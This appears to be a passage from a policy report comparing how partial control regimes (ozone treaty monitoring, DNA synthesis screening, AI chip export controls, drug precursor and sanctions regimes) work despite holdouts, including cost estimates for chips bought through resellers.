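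The ozone regime can tolerate more violations than DNA screening can. Factories released thousands of extra tons of ozone-depleting gas a year for several years, and the treaty's members still had time to correct it. Instruments can detect those emissions in the atmosphere, but no comparable instrument can detect an unscreened DNA order, and the first sign of one could be an outbreak. Large chip clusters are somewhere in between, since their power use makes them hard to hide.

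Even the ozone network has too few stations in some regions, so researchers never identified the source of the rest of the increase. At their meeting in November 2026, members failed to agree on new stations or on measures against illegal trade. The Ozone Secretariat also reports a continuing gap between reported and observed emissions of another gas, HFC-23.

### What partial regimes have achieved

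The cases suggest that a control can be useful even with holdouts. California's 1995 shortage lasted only months, but it halved hospital admissions for amphetamines. Russia did not recover about half of the trade it lost, and companies that had relied on the banned imports lost revenue. Automatic exchange of bank information helped reduce evasion greatly even without the United States.

The value of a control that only delays users and raises their costs depends on who the users are. At the price in Singapore's case, about $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion. The two resellers for whom Epoch AI gives prices charged about 28 and 106 percent more than the manufacturer. At those markups, a laboratory would pay an extra $700 million to $2.6 billion for that many chips. Even a rich company would notice that expense, and an AI developer delayed by a year can lose its place among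 the leaders. Moonshot's expected wait between major models if it loses all its overseas computing shows how a partial control could have that effect.

Higher input prices are much less effective against fentanyl or missiles, because the input is a small part of their cost, so those controls have to cause an actual shortage. A shortage can happen before coverage is complete, and the fentanyl shortage may be an example.

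Of these regimes, DNA screening benefits least from imposing cost and delay. The materials are so cheap that doubling the price would deter almost nobody. Partial screening can still stop careless attackers and some of those who can't tell which providers screen.
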